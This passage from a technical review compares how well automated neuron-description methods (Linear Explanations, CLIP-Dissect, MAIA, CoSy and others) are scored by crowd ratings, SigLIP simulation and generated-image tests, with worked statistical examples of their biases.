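Linear Explanations came first in all four columns, as it had in 2025. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, the two methods built on large language models, again did not beat the simpler ones. They came closest in 2025, when Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.158 on the ResNet-50 with a uniform prior and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.150, each with a standard error of 0.013. Describe-and-Dissect no longer leads CLIP-Dissect in the newer data.

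*Beyond Top Activations* says Linear Explanations succeeded because it was the only method in the comparison designed to explain the whole range of activations. The two language-model methods focus on the most activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and their descriptions also vary more in quality. MAIA produced some of the best descriptions in the study, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one ResNet-50 neuron, but for some other neurons it returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters cannot check against an image.

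This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because CLIP-Dissect also relies on the most activating images and came second on average. Raters' mistakes may also account for part of the gap, since they lower the scores of specific descriptions more than those of broad ones. However, Describe-and-Dissect fell further behind with the SigLIP prior, which was the more accurate of the two priors in the validation test. If raters' mistakes were its main problem, it should have caught up, unless SigLIP is also bad at recognising what Describe-and-Dissect's longer descriptions name.

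The comparison also favours Linear Explanations, because the study scores descriptions by roughly what that method optimises. Someone who cares only about the strongest activations might rank the methods differently.

All the scores are low. *Beyond Top Activations* concludes that either description methods need to improve or networks need to become more interpretable. The experimenters think that many ResNet-50 neurons are polysemantic, such as one that responds to both trains and invertebrates. A few ViT-B-16 neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats.

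A correlation of 0.2 can also reflect a strong response to a rare concept. By the formula for rare concepts, if a concept appears in 0.1% of the images and its true correlation with the unit is 0.2, those images activate the unit 6.3 standard deviations more than average. The label "ibex" could then be a good guide to the unit's strongest activations and still leave most of its variation unexplained.

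### How much the result depends on SigLIP

Almost every step used a SigLIP model. The winning version of Linear Explanations learns its descriptions from SigLIP's estimates of which concepts each image shows. A smaller SigLIP model selected the images for the raters and supplied one of the two priors. If SigLIP wrongly labels certain images "coral reef", Linear Explanations could choose that description, and the same images could then raise the description's score.

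The SigLIP prior can outweigh the raters' votes. The 2025 version limited this prior to values between 0.001 and 0.999. With three raters and an error rate of 23%, an image with a prior of 0.999 still has a concept value of 0.96 after three no votes, and an image with a prior of 0.001 reaches only 0.04 after three yes votes.

The uniform prior removes this influence, and the lead of Linear Explanations shrinks. Averaged over the two networks, its score is 45% higher than CLIP-Dissect's with the SigLIP prior and 17% higher with the uniform prior. The 17% lead is a difference of 0.016, with a standard error of about 0.012, so it could easily be due to chance. In the study's own significance tests with the uniform prior, the p-value for Linear Explanations against CLIP-Dissect was 0.06 on the ResNet-50 and 0.43 on the ViT-B-16, while all its leads over the other three methods were significant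 at the 5% level. The published means and standard errors imply somewhat lower p-values against CLIP-Dissect, about 0.04 and 0.32. All five methods described the same neurons, so a test that compared them neuron by neuron might have been more decisive.

Bias towards methods that use SigLIP is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the priors. On the ResNet-50, switching from the uniform prior to SigLIP's raised the score of INVERT, which never uses SigLIP, by 51% and that of Linear Explanations by 43%. On the ViT-B-16, the scores of MAIA and Linear Explanations both more than doubled. A good prior corrects raters' mistakes for any description that SigLIP can match to images accurately, so scores should rise even for descriptions written without SigLIP.

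The experimenters repeated the analysis with SigLIP 2, a newer and larger model, as the prior. Linear Explanations again came first, with 0.179 and 0.259, so the result doesn't depend on one particular model. However, SigLIP 2 may well share many of the original model's mistakes, and a prior from an unrelated model would have been a stricter test.

Even with the uniform prior, the choice of images still depended on SigLIP. Weighting corrects for this on average, so SigLIP's influence should mainly make the scores less precise. Scores are noisier for descriptions that SigLIP matches poorly to images, and these are more likely to be MAIA's free text than the one-concept descriptions of Linear Explanations. The added noise would make differences between methods harder to detect, but it wouldn't consistently favour one method.

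The uniform prior has its own weakness, which is that 540 ratings per description are not many. In the validation test, SigLIP's automatic labels with no human ratings at all were about as accurate as 800 ratings combined by a uniform prior. The scores that depend least on SigLIP are therefore also the least reliable. (The test used ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well, so it probably flatters SigLIP as a judge of free text.)

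Another check used no human raters. For each class in three other datasets, the experimenters found the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest in meaning to the class name, then used AUC to measure how well its activation picked out images of that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, neurons found through Linear Explanations averaged 0.787 and those found through CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.763. On Places365 the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.727 and 0.726. Describe-and-Dissect scored lower on all three datasets. The check did not include MAIA.

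These results are good evidence that Linear Explanations describes such neurons better than INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA do, at least by correlation. They don't settle whether it is better than CLIP-Dissect, because it leads clearly only in scores that rely on SigLIP for the prior. Oikarinen and Weng, two of the study's four authors, created both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, so they had no obvious reason to favour one over the other.

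The study also scored descriptions on the ImageNet validation images, which most of the methods had already used to generate those descriptions. With so many images, chance should raise a correlation by no more than about 0.02, but the lead over CLIP-Dissect with a uniform prior is about the same size.

### Who did the rating, and which neurons they rated

The workers were based in the United States, and each had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They still often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 descriptions and 0.19 for the ViT-B-16 descriptions. It was 0.40 for the ten neurons in the validation test, for which the experimenters had chosen clear concepts. When three of the study's authors rated images for those ten neurons, their kappa was 0.77.

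The low agreement in the main study is partly due to vague descriptions, since people disagree about which pictures match them. The error rate of 23% was measured on clear concepts, so it may be too low for these descriptions. The Bayesian formula would then give the raters' labels too much weight.

Collecting more ratings can correct careless answers, but it doesn't help when most workers lack the knowledge to judge a description. Few people can tell an ibex from a chamois, for example. If a method correctly describes a unit as "chamois", three workers may all mistakenly say yes to the same pictures of ibexes, and "mountain goat" may score higher than the correct description. The experimenters acknowledge that their study may favour simple descriptions for this reason, and suggest hiring experts to judge descriptions from specialised fields.

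The result is also limited to neurons from late layers of networks trained on ImageNet, where many units respond to kinds of animals and objects. Network Dissection was not among the final five, but its labels for colours, textures and scenes might suit earlier layers or networks trained on places. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because a feature with a single meaning is easier to describe from the images that activate it most.

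The results for those two methods also depend on language models from 2024. The experimenters ran Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and MAIA with GPT-4o. Running MAIA cost $65 for the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for the 100 ViT-B-16 neurons. Newer models would probably write more consistent descriptions, but a better model wouldn't by itself stop Describe-and-Dissect from writing descriptions that are too specific, because the method would still show the model only the images that activate the unit most.

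## Predicting activations from the description with a model

The crowd workers in *Beyond Top Activations* labelled 180 images for each description, while a model can label 10,000 at almost no cost. Simulation scoring uses a model, called the simulator, to predict from the description alone how strongly each image will activate the unit. The score is usually the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

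Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They showed GPT-4 the five text excerpts that most activated a neuron and asked it to describe what the excerpts had in common. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on five to ten new excerpts. A good description should let a reader who knows nothing else about the neuron make accurate predictions.

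### SigLIP as the simulator

Oikarinen and Weng adapted simulation to vision networks. They wanted a simulator that could take any text, would predict roughly what a person would, and was a different model from the one that produced the description. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 both to produce descriptions and to predict activations from them. If one model does both, it can misuse a word in the description and then misread it in the same way, so a description that would mislead a person gets a high score.

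They chose SigLIP, which converts a text and an image into vectors t and v and measures how well they match by the dot product t · v. They turned this similarity into a probability that the image shows the concept:

P(concept | image) = σ(m · t · v + m · b)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The probability is one half when the similarity equals −b, and m sets how steeply it rises around that point. Oikarinen and Weng fitted m and b once, for all concepts together, so that the probabilities matched ImageNet's class labels and the broader WordNet categories. They preferred SigLIP to CLIP because its training treats each text separately. CLIP's training makes texts compete for an image, which suits pictures that show several things less well.

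SigLIP needs to process each image only once, and each additional description requires only one new text vector. Scoring each description on all 10,000 test images therefore took little compute.

### Simulating a weighted list

Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted list of concepts. The predicted activation is the sum of the concepts' probabilities, each multiplied by its weight:

prediction = w₁ · P(concept 1 | image) + w₂ · P(concept 2 | image) + …

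A plain phrase is a list with one concept and a weight of 1. For the description "3 × dog + 2 × cat", four invented images might give these values:

| Image | P(dog) | P(cat) | Prediction | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| a cat | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| a dog and a cat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| a car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The correlation is 0.93. The largest error is on the picture with both animals, because a weighted sum adds the two responses and this unit doesn't. Multiplying both weights by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, so only their ratio affects it.

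Real lists can combine largely unrelated concepts. For one ResNet-50 neuron that CLIP-Dissect labelled "lobster", Linear Explanations found 2.45 × "decapod crustacean" + 1.30 × "wind instrument" + 0.47. The constant 0.47 doesn't affect the correlation.

To score methods that produce logical formulas, Oikarinen and colleagues combine the probabilities as follows:

P(A AND B) = P(A) · P(B)

P(A OR B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) · (1 − P(B))

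P(NOT A) = 1 − P(A)

The formula "dog OR cat" gives 0.91 for both the dog and the cat, so it can't represent the unit's stronger response to dogs.

### Correlations by method

For their first crowd study, in 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to compare many methods on the last block of a ResNet-50 and the last layer of a ViT-B/16. The table gives mean correlations. The ResNet-50 figure in its last row is from the 2024 paper on Linear Explanations.

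| Method | Concepts per description | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | one phrase | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MAIA | one phrase | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | one phrase | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| INVERT | 1 | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Linear Explanations, human labels | 1 | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP labels | 1 | 0.241 | 0.297 |
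| Compositional Explanations | 3 | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 15 | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| INVERT | 3 | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Linear Explanations, human labels | 4.4 and 2.0 on average | 0.292 | 0.324 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP labels | 4.7 and 1.8 on average | 0.377 | 0.349 |

Linear Explanations with SigLIP labels scores highest on both networks, even when limited to one concept. As in the crowd study, the score favours this method because it measures roughly what the method optimises. Methods that use Broden's labels score badly, probably because Broden has few words for animal species. Some of them are also designed for activation maps, but the ViT units have only a single number, so the experimenters copied it to every position of an artificial map.

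Extra concepts help only if the method combines them well. INVERT's score on the ViT-B/16 falls from 0.134 to 0.110 when it uses three concepts instead of one. Clustered Compositional Explanations, the method by La Rosa and colleagues, uses 15 concepts and still scores below CLIP-Dissect, which uses a single word.

The way the scorers convert the method's descriptions into numbers may be part of the problem. Its five formulas each cover one part of the activation range. The simulator multiplies each formula's probability by the midpoint of its part and adds up the results. If the parts run from 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on up to 10, an image that fits the second and fifth formulas gets a prediction of 3 + 9 = 12, which is above the top of the range.

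The order of the methods can also change between implementations. *LINE* uses correlation with SigLIP's similarities to check that its labels fit real photographs as well as generated ones. On 100 units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it ranks Describe-and-Dissect above INVERT and INVERT above CLIP-Dissect, the reverse of the table's order. One possible reason is that converting similarities to probabilities with the σ function flattens the differences among images that clearly don't fit, so correlations with raw similarities can differ from correlations with calibrated probabilities.

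LINE's own labels have the highest average correlation over six networks. However, according to the paper, a bug in the original code affected Describe-and-Dissect on two of them. On the other four, all ResNets, Describe-and-Dissect has a slightly higher average than LINE.

### What a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 means

If a prediction has a correlation of r with the activations, the best linear rescaling of it explains a share r² of their variance. A correlation of 0.2 therefore explains 4% and a correlation of 0.4 explains 16%. Compared with always guessing the unit's average activation, the typical error shrinks by

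1 − √(1 − r²)

which is 2% for a correlation of 0.2 and 8% for 0.4. Most of a unit's variation remains unexplained, even by the best method.

Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network a description captures. They replaced the neuron's activations with rescaled predictions and recorded how much the network's loss on each image changed. Their ablation score is

1 − (total change in loss with predicted activations) / (total change in loss with the average activation)

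A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average activation scores 0. On ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.073 with SigLIP labels and 0.043 with human labels, while CLIP-Dissect scored 0.022.

These values are close to what the correlations imply. If the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation, the ablation score should be about 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. That gives 0.074 for a correlation of 0.377 and 0.044 for 0.292. The formula underestimates the scores of weaker methods (it gives 0.008 for Network Dissection, which scored 0.017), perhaps because a few well-described neurons raise their average.

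Averages also hide large differences between units. Some ViT neurons have correlations above 0.9, while about 5% of the ViT-B/16 neurons never activate on any probing image. Leaving out these inactive neurons raises the average for Linear Explanations from 0.349 to 0.363.

Oikarinen and Weng give three possible reasons for the low scores. The units may have no simple description, the descriptions may be poor, or the simulator may be poor. They suspect that the units account for much of the problem, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

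### Samples that are half top activations

Scoring thousands of inputs with GPT-4 as the simulator costs too much, and a small random sample may contain no inputs that activate the unit. Bills and colleagues therefore used top-and-random samples, in which half the inputs are those that activate the unit most and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues list two studies of sparse autoencoder features that used the same sampling with Spearman correlation.

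This sampling makes overly broad descriptions look better. For example, the dog unit from before is active on exactly the 500 dog images in a dataset of 10,000 images, 4,000 of which show animals. For simplicity, suppose its activation is 1 on those 500 images and 0 on the rest.

| Images scored | Share that activate the unit | Share that show animals | Correlation for "dog" | Correlation for "animal" |
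|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole dataset | 5% | 40% | 1 | 0.28 |
| half top, half random | 52.5% | 70% | 1 | 0.69 |

The score for "animal" improves because images of animals other than dogs, which count against it, fall from 35% of the dataset to 17.5% of the sample, while dog images become ten times as common.

With a rare concept, the score can depend on recall alone. Suppose none of the random images activates the unit or fits the description. If a share R of the top images fits, the correlation is

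√(R / (2 − R))

R is the recall on the top images, and nothing else affects the score. This is common. If a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 images and its description also fits 100 inactive ones, the 50 random images in a sample will include none of those 100 inactive images 95% of the time. The description then gets the same score as a correct one. In the extra labels test, correlation on top-and-random samples fell for only about 60% of real units, while correlation on the whole dataset fell for nearly all of them.

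The crowd study's weighting can correct this bias. In the dog example, active images make up 5% of the dataset and 52.5% of the sample, so each has a weight of 0.05/0.525, or about 0.095. Each inactive image has a weight of 0.95/0.475, or 2. With these weights, the share of animals is again 40%, and the correlation for "animal" falls back to 0.28. Oikarinen and colleagues apply such weights to the mean and standard deviation as well as to the final average. Weighting only the final average would leave part of the bias.

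Weights can't correct for images that are missing from the sample. In the example with 100 unwanted images, 95% of samples give the broad description too high a score, and the other 5% give it a score that is far too low. SigLIP takes little compute as a simulator, so it is better to score every image. Oikarinen and Weng note that their test images correspond to the hardest setting in the original work, where all inputs were random. In that setting, most descriptions of language-model neurons had ablation scores very close to 0.

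### Masks, yes-or-no answers and judges

SigLIP gives one probability for a whole image, so it can't predict which part of the image activates a unit. This is a problem for vision-language models such as LLaVA 1.5, which convert each image patch into a visual token, so a neuron has a separate activation for every patch. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-4o to describe these neurons but found that it couldn't locate objects well enough to predict the activations.

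One method uses Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines whatever a text names. For a neuron described as "concept related to lamps", it outlines the lamps in a picture. The predicted activation is 1 for patches inside the outline and 0 for the rest. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activations.

This method tests where a neuron is active more strictly than how strongly. Suppose a lamp covers 20 of a picture's 500 patches, and the neuron is active only on the 10 that show the lampshade, equally on each. The correlation for "lamp" is only 0.70 on that picture, which is reasonable because "lampshade" would be more accurate. But a mask can't predict that one lamp will activate the neuron more than another. Masks also suit objects better than actions. Xu and colleagues found neurons that respond to both images and text about states such as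 walking or running, and it is unclear which patches of a picture show "running".

Researchers who study language models often use a simpler variant called detection, in which a model uses the description to predict whether each input should activate the unit. For images, a vision-language model can do this. Yes-or-no predictions are easier to make than predictions of exact activations, but they leave out how strongly the unit activates, so detection doesn't show whether a description fits the unit's strong or weak activations better.

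Detection scores also depend heavily on which inputs the experimenter includes. The description "animal" gets an F1 of about 0.85 for the dog unit if half of the inputs are active and half are random inactive ones, but only 0.22 on the whole dataset. The experimenter therefore has to match the dataset's share of active inputs or correct for the difference by weighting.

Vision-language models can also judge a unit's top images. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, along with maps of where it was active, and asked whether the images reflected a single coherent visual feature. They compared neurons that recur in independently trained models with neurons that don't, using five sets of 100 neurons of each kind at each model size. In larger OpenCLIP models, GPT-5.4 judged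 that more of the recurring neurons and fewer of the others reflected a single feature.

The judge's answer is about the unit rather than any particular description of it. Researchers could also ask a judge whether a given description fits the top images, but this would only automate the human ratings, so it would still measure recall. In a stricter test, the judge would name the shared feature and then use that name to predict activations on held-out images, which is simulation again. Dravid and colleagues advise treating their measure as evidence of relative trends across many neurons.

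### Concepts that the simulator doesn't recognise

If SigLIP hasn't learned a word, its probabilities are nearly unrelated to whether the concept is in the image, and even a correct description can score close to 0. Oikarinen and Weng suspect this happened with some of ImageNet's broader categories, such as "leporid", the family that includes rabbits. They think this is one reason Linear Explanations scored lower with human labels than with SigLIP's. A person who didn't know the word could look it up, as the crowd study's instructions suggested.

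The problem may be fairly common, since SigLIP hardly detected the concepts of about 11% of the ResNet-50 neurons in the crowd study's simulation. Free-form descriptions may name things that are harder to recognise than ImageNet's categories.

Scores in early layers are lower too. CLIP-Dissect averages 0.067 in the first block of the ResNet-50 and 0.187 in the last, while Linear Explanations averages 0.231 and 0.377. Oikarinen and Weng think this is partly because units in early layers are harder to describe, and partly because SigLIP can't predict activations at particular positions. Low scores in early layers are therefore weak evidence against the descriptions.

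### Errors shared with the description method

The best-scoring version of Linear Explanations learns from SigLIP's labels, and another SigLIP model then scores it. To see how much using SigLIP for both helps the score, Oikarinen and Weng repeated the evaluation with a CLIP model as the simulator. The table shows the mean correlations for ResNet-50.

| Method | SigLIP simulator | CLIP simulator | Change |
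|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.100 | −19% |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.079 | −14% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 | −8% |
| Linear Explanations, human labels | 0.292 | 0.255 | −13% |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP labels | 0.377 | 0.296 | −22% |

All the scores fell, probably because this CLIP model is a weaker simulator. Linear Explanations with SigLIP labels lost the most, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, lost the least. We would expect this pattern if descriptions score higher when the simulator is related to the model used to produce them, though Network Dissection, which uses neither model, fell by almost as large a percentage as Linear Explanations.

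The two versions of Linear Explanations allow a better comparison because they differ mainly in where their labels come from. The version with SigLIP labels scored 29% higher than the version with human labels when SigLIP was the simulator, and 16% higher when CLIP was. On a ResNet-18 trained on places, the lead also fell, from 29% to 12%. With CLIP labels and SigLIP as the simulator, the correlation on ResNet-50 was 0.324, 11% above the version with human labels. About half of the original lead may therefore come from using related models for labeling and simulation.

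A larger vocabulary explains only some of the rest. When Oikarinen and Weng limited the SigLIP version to ImageNet's 1,000 class names, it still scored 0.338, even though the human-label version could also use the broader categories. SigLIP's labels may be more complete than ImageNet's, but they may also contain mistakes that the simulator repeats.

Replacing SigLIP with CLIP can't reveal mistakes that both models make. Finding those requires human labels. The methods ranked in a broadly similar order in the crowd study, so the choice of simulator affects the size of the lead more than which method comes first.

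### Long and negated descriptions

A simulator may also make wrong predictions when a description is more complicated than a noun. Suppose a unit is active on grass only when there are no animals on it. SigLIP might match the correct description, "grass without animals", to a picture of cows in a meadow, because the picture shows both grass and animals.

A logical formula avoids this problem. For "grass AND NOT animal", SigLIP scores each noun separately and the formula handles the negation. If SigLIP gives the meadow 0.9 for "grass" and 0.95 for "animal", the prediction is 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.045. An empty lawn with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 gets 0.88. Free-text methods such as MAIA still have the problem because SigLIP scores the whole phrase at once. SigLIP also returns a probability for texts that can't be checked, such as "Undetermined Selectivity".

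Direct evidence of how often SigLIP misreads long or negated descriptions of units is hard to find. On ResNet-50, SigLIP scored Describe-and-Dissect's longer descriptions 19% below CLIP-Dissect's, while human raters with a uniform prior scored the two methods about equally. SigLIP may therefore score longer descriptions too low, but there was no such clear difference on the ViT-B/16. A direct test would use units with known concepts to compare SigLIP's scores for a short name, a long paraphrase and a negated version of the same description.

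## Generating images from the description and measuring the response

A simulator such as SigLIP scores a description on images that already exist. If the probing dataset has no accordions, the score can't show whether accordions activate the unit. A text-to-image model, which draws a picture from a written prompt, can supply the missing images. The scorer uses the description as the prompt, runs the generated images through the network and checks whether they activate the unit. This works for any text the generator can draw and requires no labeled images. Kopf and colleagues turned the idea into a standard procedure called CoSy, short for "Concept Synthesis".

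### CoSy step by step

CoSy puts the description, X, into a fixed prompt. For networks trained on ImageNet, the prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of X". Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) generates 50 images from this prompt. CoSy compares these with a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset the network was trained on. It runs both sets through the network and pools the activations by averaging.

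Let a_1 to a_n be the unit's activations on the n control images and b_1 to b_m its activations on the m generated images. The two scores are

AUC = (number of pairs with a_i < b_j) / (n · m)

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / σ_a

where σ_a is the standard deviation of the control activations. In the terms used here, the first score is an inverse AUC. MAD, unlike AUC, depends on how far apart the activations are. It is 0 for an unrelated description and has no upper limit.

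Suppose five control images have activations of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, and three generated images have 3, 5 and 7. The generated image has the higher activation in 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 of the 15 pairs, so AUC is 13/15, or 0.87. The mean activation is 5 for the generated images and 2 for the controls, and the standard deviation of the control activations is 2.35, so MAD is (5 − 2)/2.35, or 1.28.

Suppose the description is "dog" and the control image with an activation of 6 also shows a dog. Without that image, AUC would be 1 and MAD would be 4.9. Including this one image lowers both scores, even though the description is equally good either way.

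The procedure is slow compared with simulation. Kopf and colleagues took about 12 minutes on three graphics processors to generate 50 images for each of three descriptions. At that rate, scoring one description for each of the 2,048 channels in the last block of a ResNet-50 would take nearly six days.

### Do the generated images resemble photographs?

Kopf and colleagues tested five prompts with two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade. For 50 random ImageNet classes and 50 scenes from Places365, they measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of generated images and those of photographs of the same class or scene.

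| Prompt | ImageNet, SDXL | ImageNet, Stable Cascade | Places365, SDXL | Places365, Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a X | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| a painting of X | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| photo of X | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| realistic photo of X | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| realistic photo of a close up of X | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The prompt asking for a painting clearly did worse than the others. The other prompts differ by at most 0.03 on either dataset, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.08 in these similarities. Kopf and colleagues chose SDXL, with the close-up prompt for objects and "photo of X" for scenes.

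The generated images are also rather uniform. With the close-up prompt, SDXL's images of an ImageNet class have an average similarity of 0.89 to each other but only 0.72 to photographs of that class. "Photo of X" gives more varied images, with an average similarity of 0.84 to each other. Kopf and colleagues want some variety because real examples of a concept vary, but the close-up prompt, which they chose because its images resemble photographs, gives the least varied images of the five prompts.

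One test of whether networks treat generated images differently from photographs used 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers. It compared each unit's activations on generated images and photographs of the unit's own class. The median activation was slightly higher on the generated images in all four networks, but the difference was small compared with its spread across classes. The generator therefore adds little to these units' scores. However, ImageNet class names are mostly concrete nouns, so this is a favourable test for a generator.

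They also regenerated the images for six classes, using ten random seeds per class. The AUC of the correct label averaged 0.998 and hardly changed from seed to seed. But a score so close to the maximum has little room to vary, so the test doesn't show how stable the scores of mediocre descriptions are.

### True and random labels

The same output units have known correct labels, so Kopf and colleagues could compare each true label's score with the score of a randomly chosen class. The table gives averages over 50 units per network.

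| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

Both scores separate true labels from random ones very well on average. But a random label is usually an obvious mistake, such as "submarine" for a unit that detects coffee mugs. The test doesn't include near misses such as "cup" or "espresso mug", which are closer to the errors that description methods make.

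Luck can also strongly affect a single description's score, which the averages don't show. The AUC of random labels has a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one random label in six gets 0.68 or more on the ResNet18, so an AUC of 0.7 for a single unit is weak evidence that its description is right. Generating more images from the same prompt would barely help. The standard deviation would be only about 0.04 for 50 unrelated images and about 0.29 for 50 identical ones, so a set of images from one prompt behaves more like one image than like 50 independent ones.

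### The benchmark

Kopf and colleagues then scored three description methods on 50 random units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. They limited INVERT to one concept per unit.

| Network and training images | AUC, MILAN | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | AUC, INVERT | MAD, MILAN | MAD, CLIP-Dissect | MAD, INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
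| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

MILAN does little better than chance on most networks. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are harder to rank. INVERT, which chooses its labels by inverse AUC, has the higher AUC on four networks, while CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD on five. On the ImageNet ResNet50, their average AUCs differ by 0.01, and each has a standard error of about 0.01.

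An AUC of 0.95 is compatible with the correlation of about 0.19 that CLIP-Dissect got from SigLIP on the same kind of unit, because a rare concept can raise a unit's activation a lot and still correlate weakly with it. By the crowd study's formula for rare concepts, a concept that appears in 0.1% of images and raises the activation by 4.98 standard deviations has a correlation of only 0.16 with the unit.

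CoSy scores from different papers are hard to compare. *LINE* repeated the benchmark with 100 units per network and got 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.88 for INVERT on the ImageNet ResNet50, while Kopf and colleagues got 0.95 and 0.96. Different random units could hardly cause a gap that large, so some of it probably comes from how each group ran the methods.

Kopf and colleagues also tested 50 units in each of the four blocks of a ResNet18 and in its output layer, adding FALCON to the comparison. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers, more clearly in MAD than in AUC. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect still scored well above the others, while MILAN and FALCON had AUCs of around 0.5.

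The comparison puts FALCON at a disadvantage because its own rules exclude most units as unexplainable, leaving only 7 in the second block, 5 in the third and 15 in the fourth. Kopf and colleagues had to switch these rules off to sample units at random. When they scored all the methods on only the units that pass FALCON's rules, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect still had high MAD scores and FALCON's were still lower.

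Scores fall in early layers partly because of the descriptions. Kopf and colleagues show several units in the second block that respond to simple patterns, but the methods mostly give them complex descriptions. The generator could also contribute, since it may not draw a simple pattern reliably even when the description is right. The benchmark can't separate the two causes.

### Control images that contain the concept

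CoSy's concept vector is 1 for every generated image and 0 for every control image, even if the control image shows what the description names. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the vector therefore has missing labels from the start, like the damaged vectors in their missing labels test.

The dog unit from before is active on exactly the 500 dog photographs in a dataset of 10,000 images. If we add 50 generated dogs to this control set and all of them activate the unit, it is active on 550 images, but only the 50 generated ones have the label "dog". The IoU of this perfect description is 50/550, or 0.09, and its correlation is 0.29. Both would be 1 if the control set contained no dogs. Metrics that are sensitive to missing labels would penalise a correct description for every real example among the controls.

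Inverse AUC is still 0.975 if ties get half credit, because the generated dogs outrank the 95% of control images without dogs and tie with the rest. The published formula gives ties no credit, which would lower the score to 0.95. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore consider it desirable for a metric to be unaffected by missing labels when the images come from a generator, but they warn against relying on such a metric alone. In their tests on real units with half of the labels missing, inverse AUC and MAD detected the problem only a little more than half the time.

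The drawback is that a description can be too narrow without losing points. If the dog unit is described as "golden retriever", all 50 generated images still activate it, and the control activations are the same for every description, so the score is the same as for "dog". Another metric wouldn't help, because the description affects only the generated images, and images of golden retrievers can't show that the unit also responds to poodles. If golden retrievers activate the unit slightly more than other dogs do, "golden retriever" scores higher than "dog".

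Inverse AUC also tolerates missing labels only as long as there are few of them. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to a concept that appears in a share ρ of the control images. The generated images outrank the controls without the concept and on average tie with the others, so

AUC = 1 − ρ/2

If the unit's activation is 1 on images with the concept and 0 on all others, then

MAD = √((1 − ρ) / ρ)

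| Share of control images with the concept | AUC of a perfect description | MAD of a perfect description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 31.6 |
| 5% | 0.975 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.0 |

A perfect description of a unit that responds to animals could therefore score below a mediocre description of a unit that responds to ibexes. The average MAD over many units depends heavily on how many of them respond to something rare.

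Kopf and colleagues removed each output unit's own class from the control set to test how much those images affected the scores. The AUC of the true labels stayed the same, and their MAD rose slightly, for example from 13.1 to 14.7 on the ViT-B/16. But an ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the control images, so there was little to remove. The effect would be much larger for a common concept, and removing its examples would require labels, which the generated images were supposed to replace.

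### Broad descriptions and typical examples

Generated images should expose a description that is too broad. If the generator produces many kinds of animals for "animal", most of them won't activate the dog unit. If one eighth of the pictures show dogs, the same share as among the animal photographs in the example, the AUC of "animal" is 0.54, close to chance. Precision measured on real images would reveal the same mistake, but computing it requires labels.

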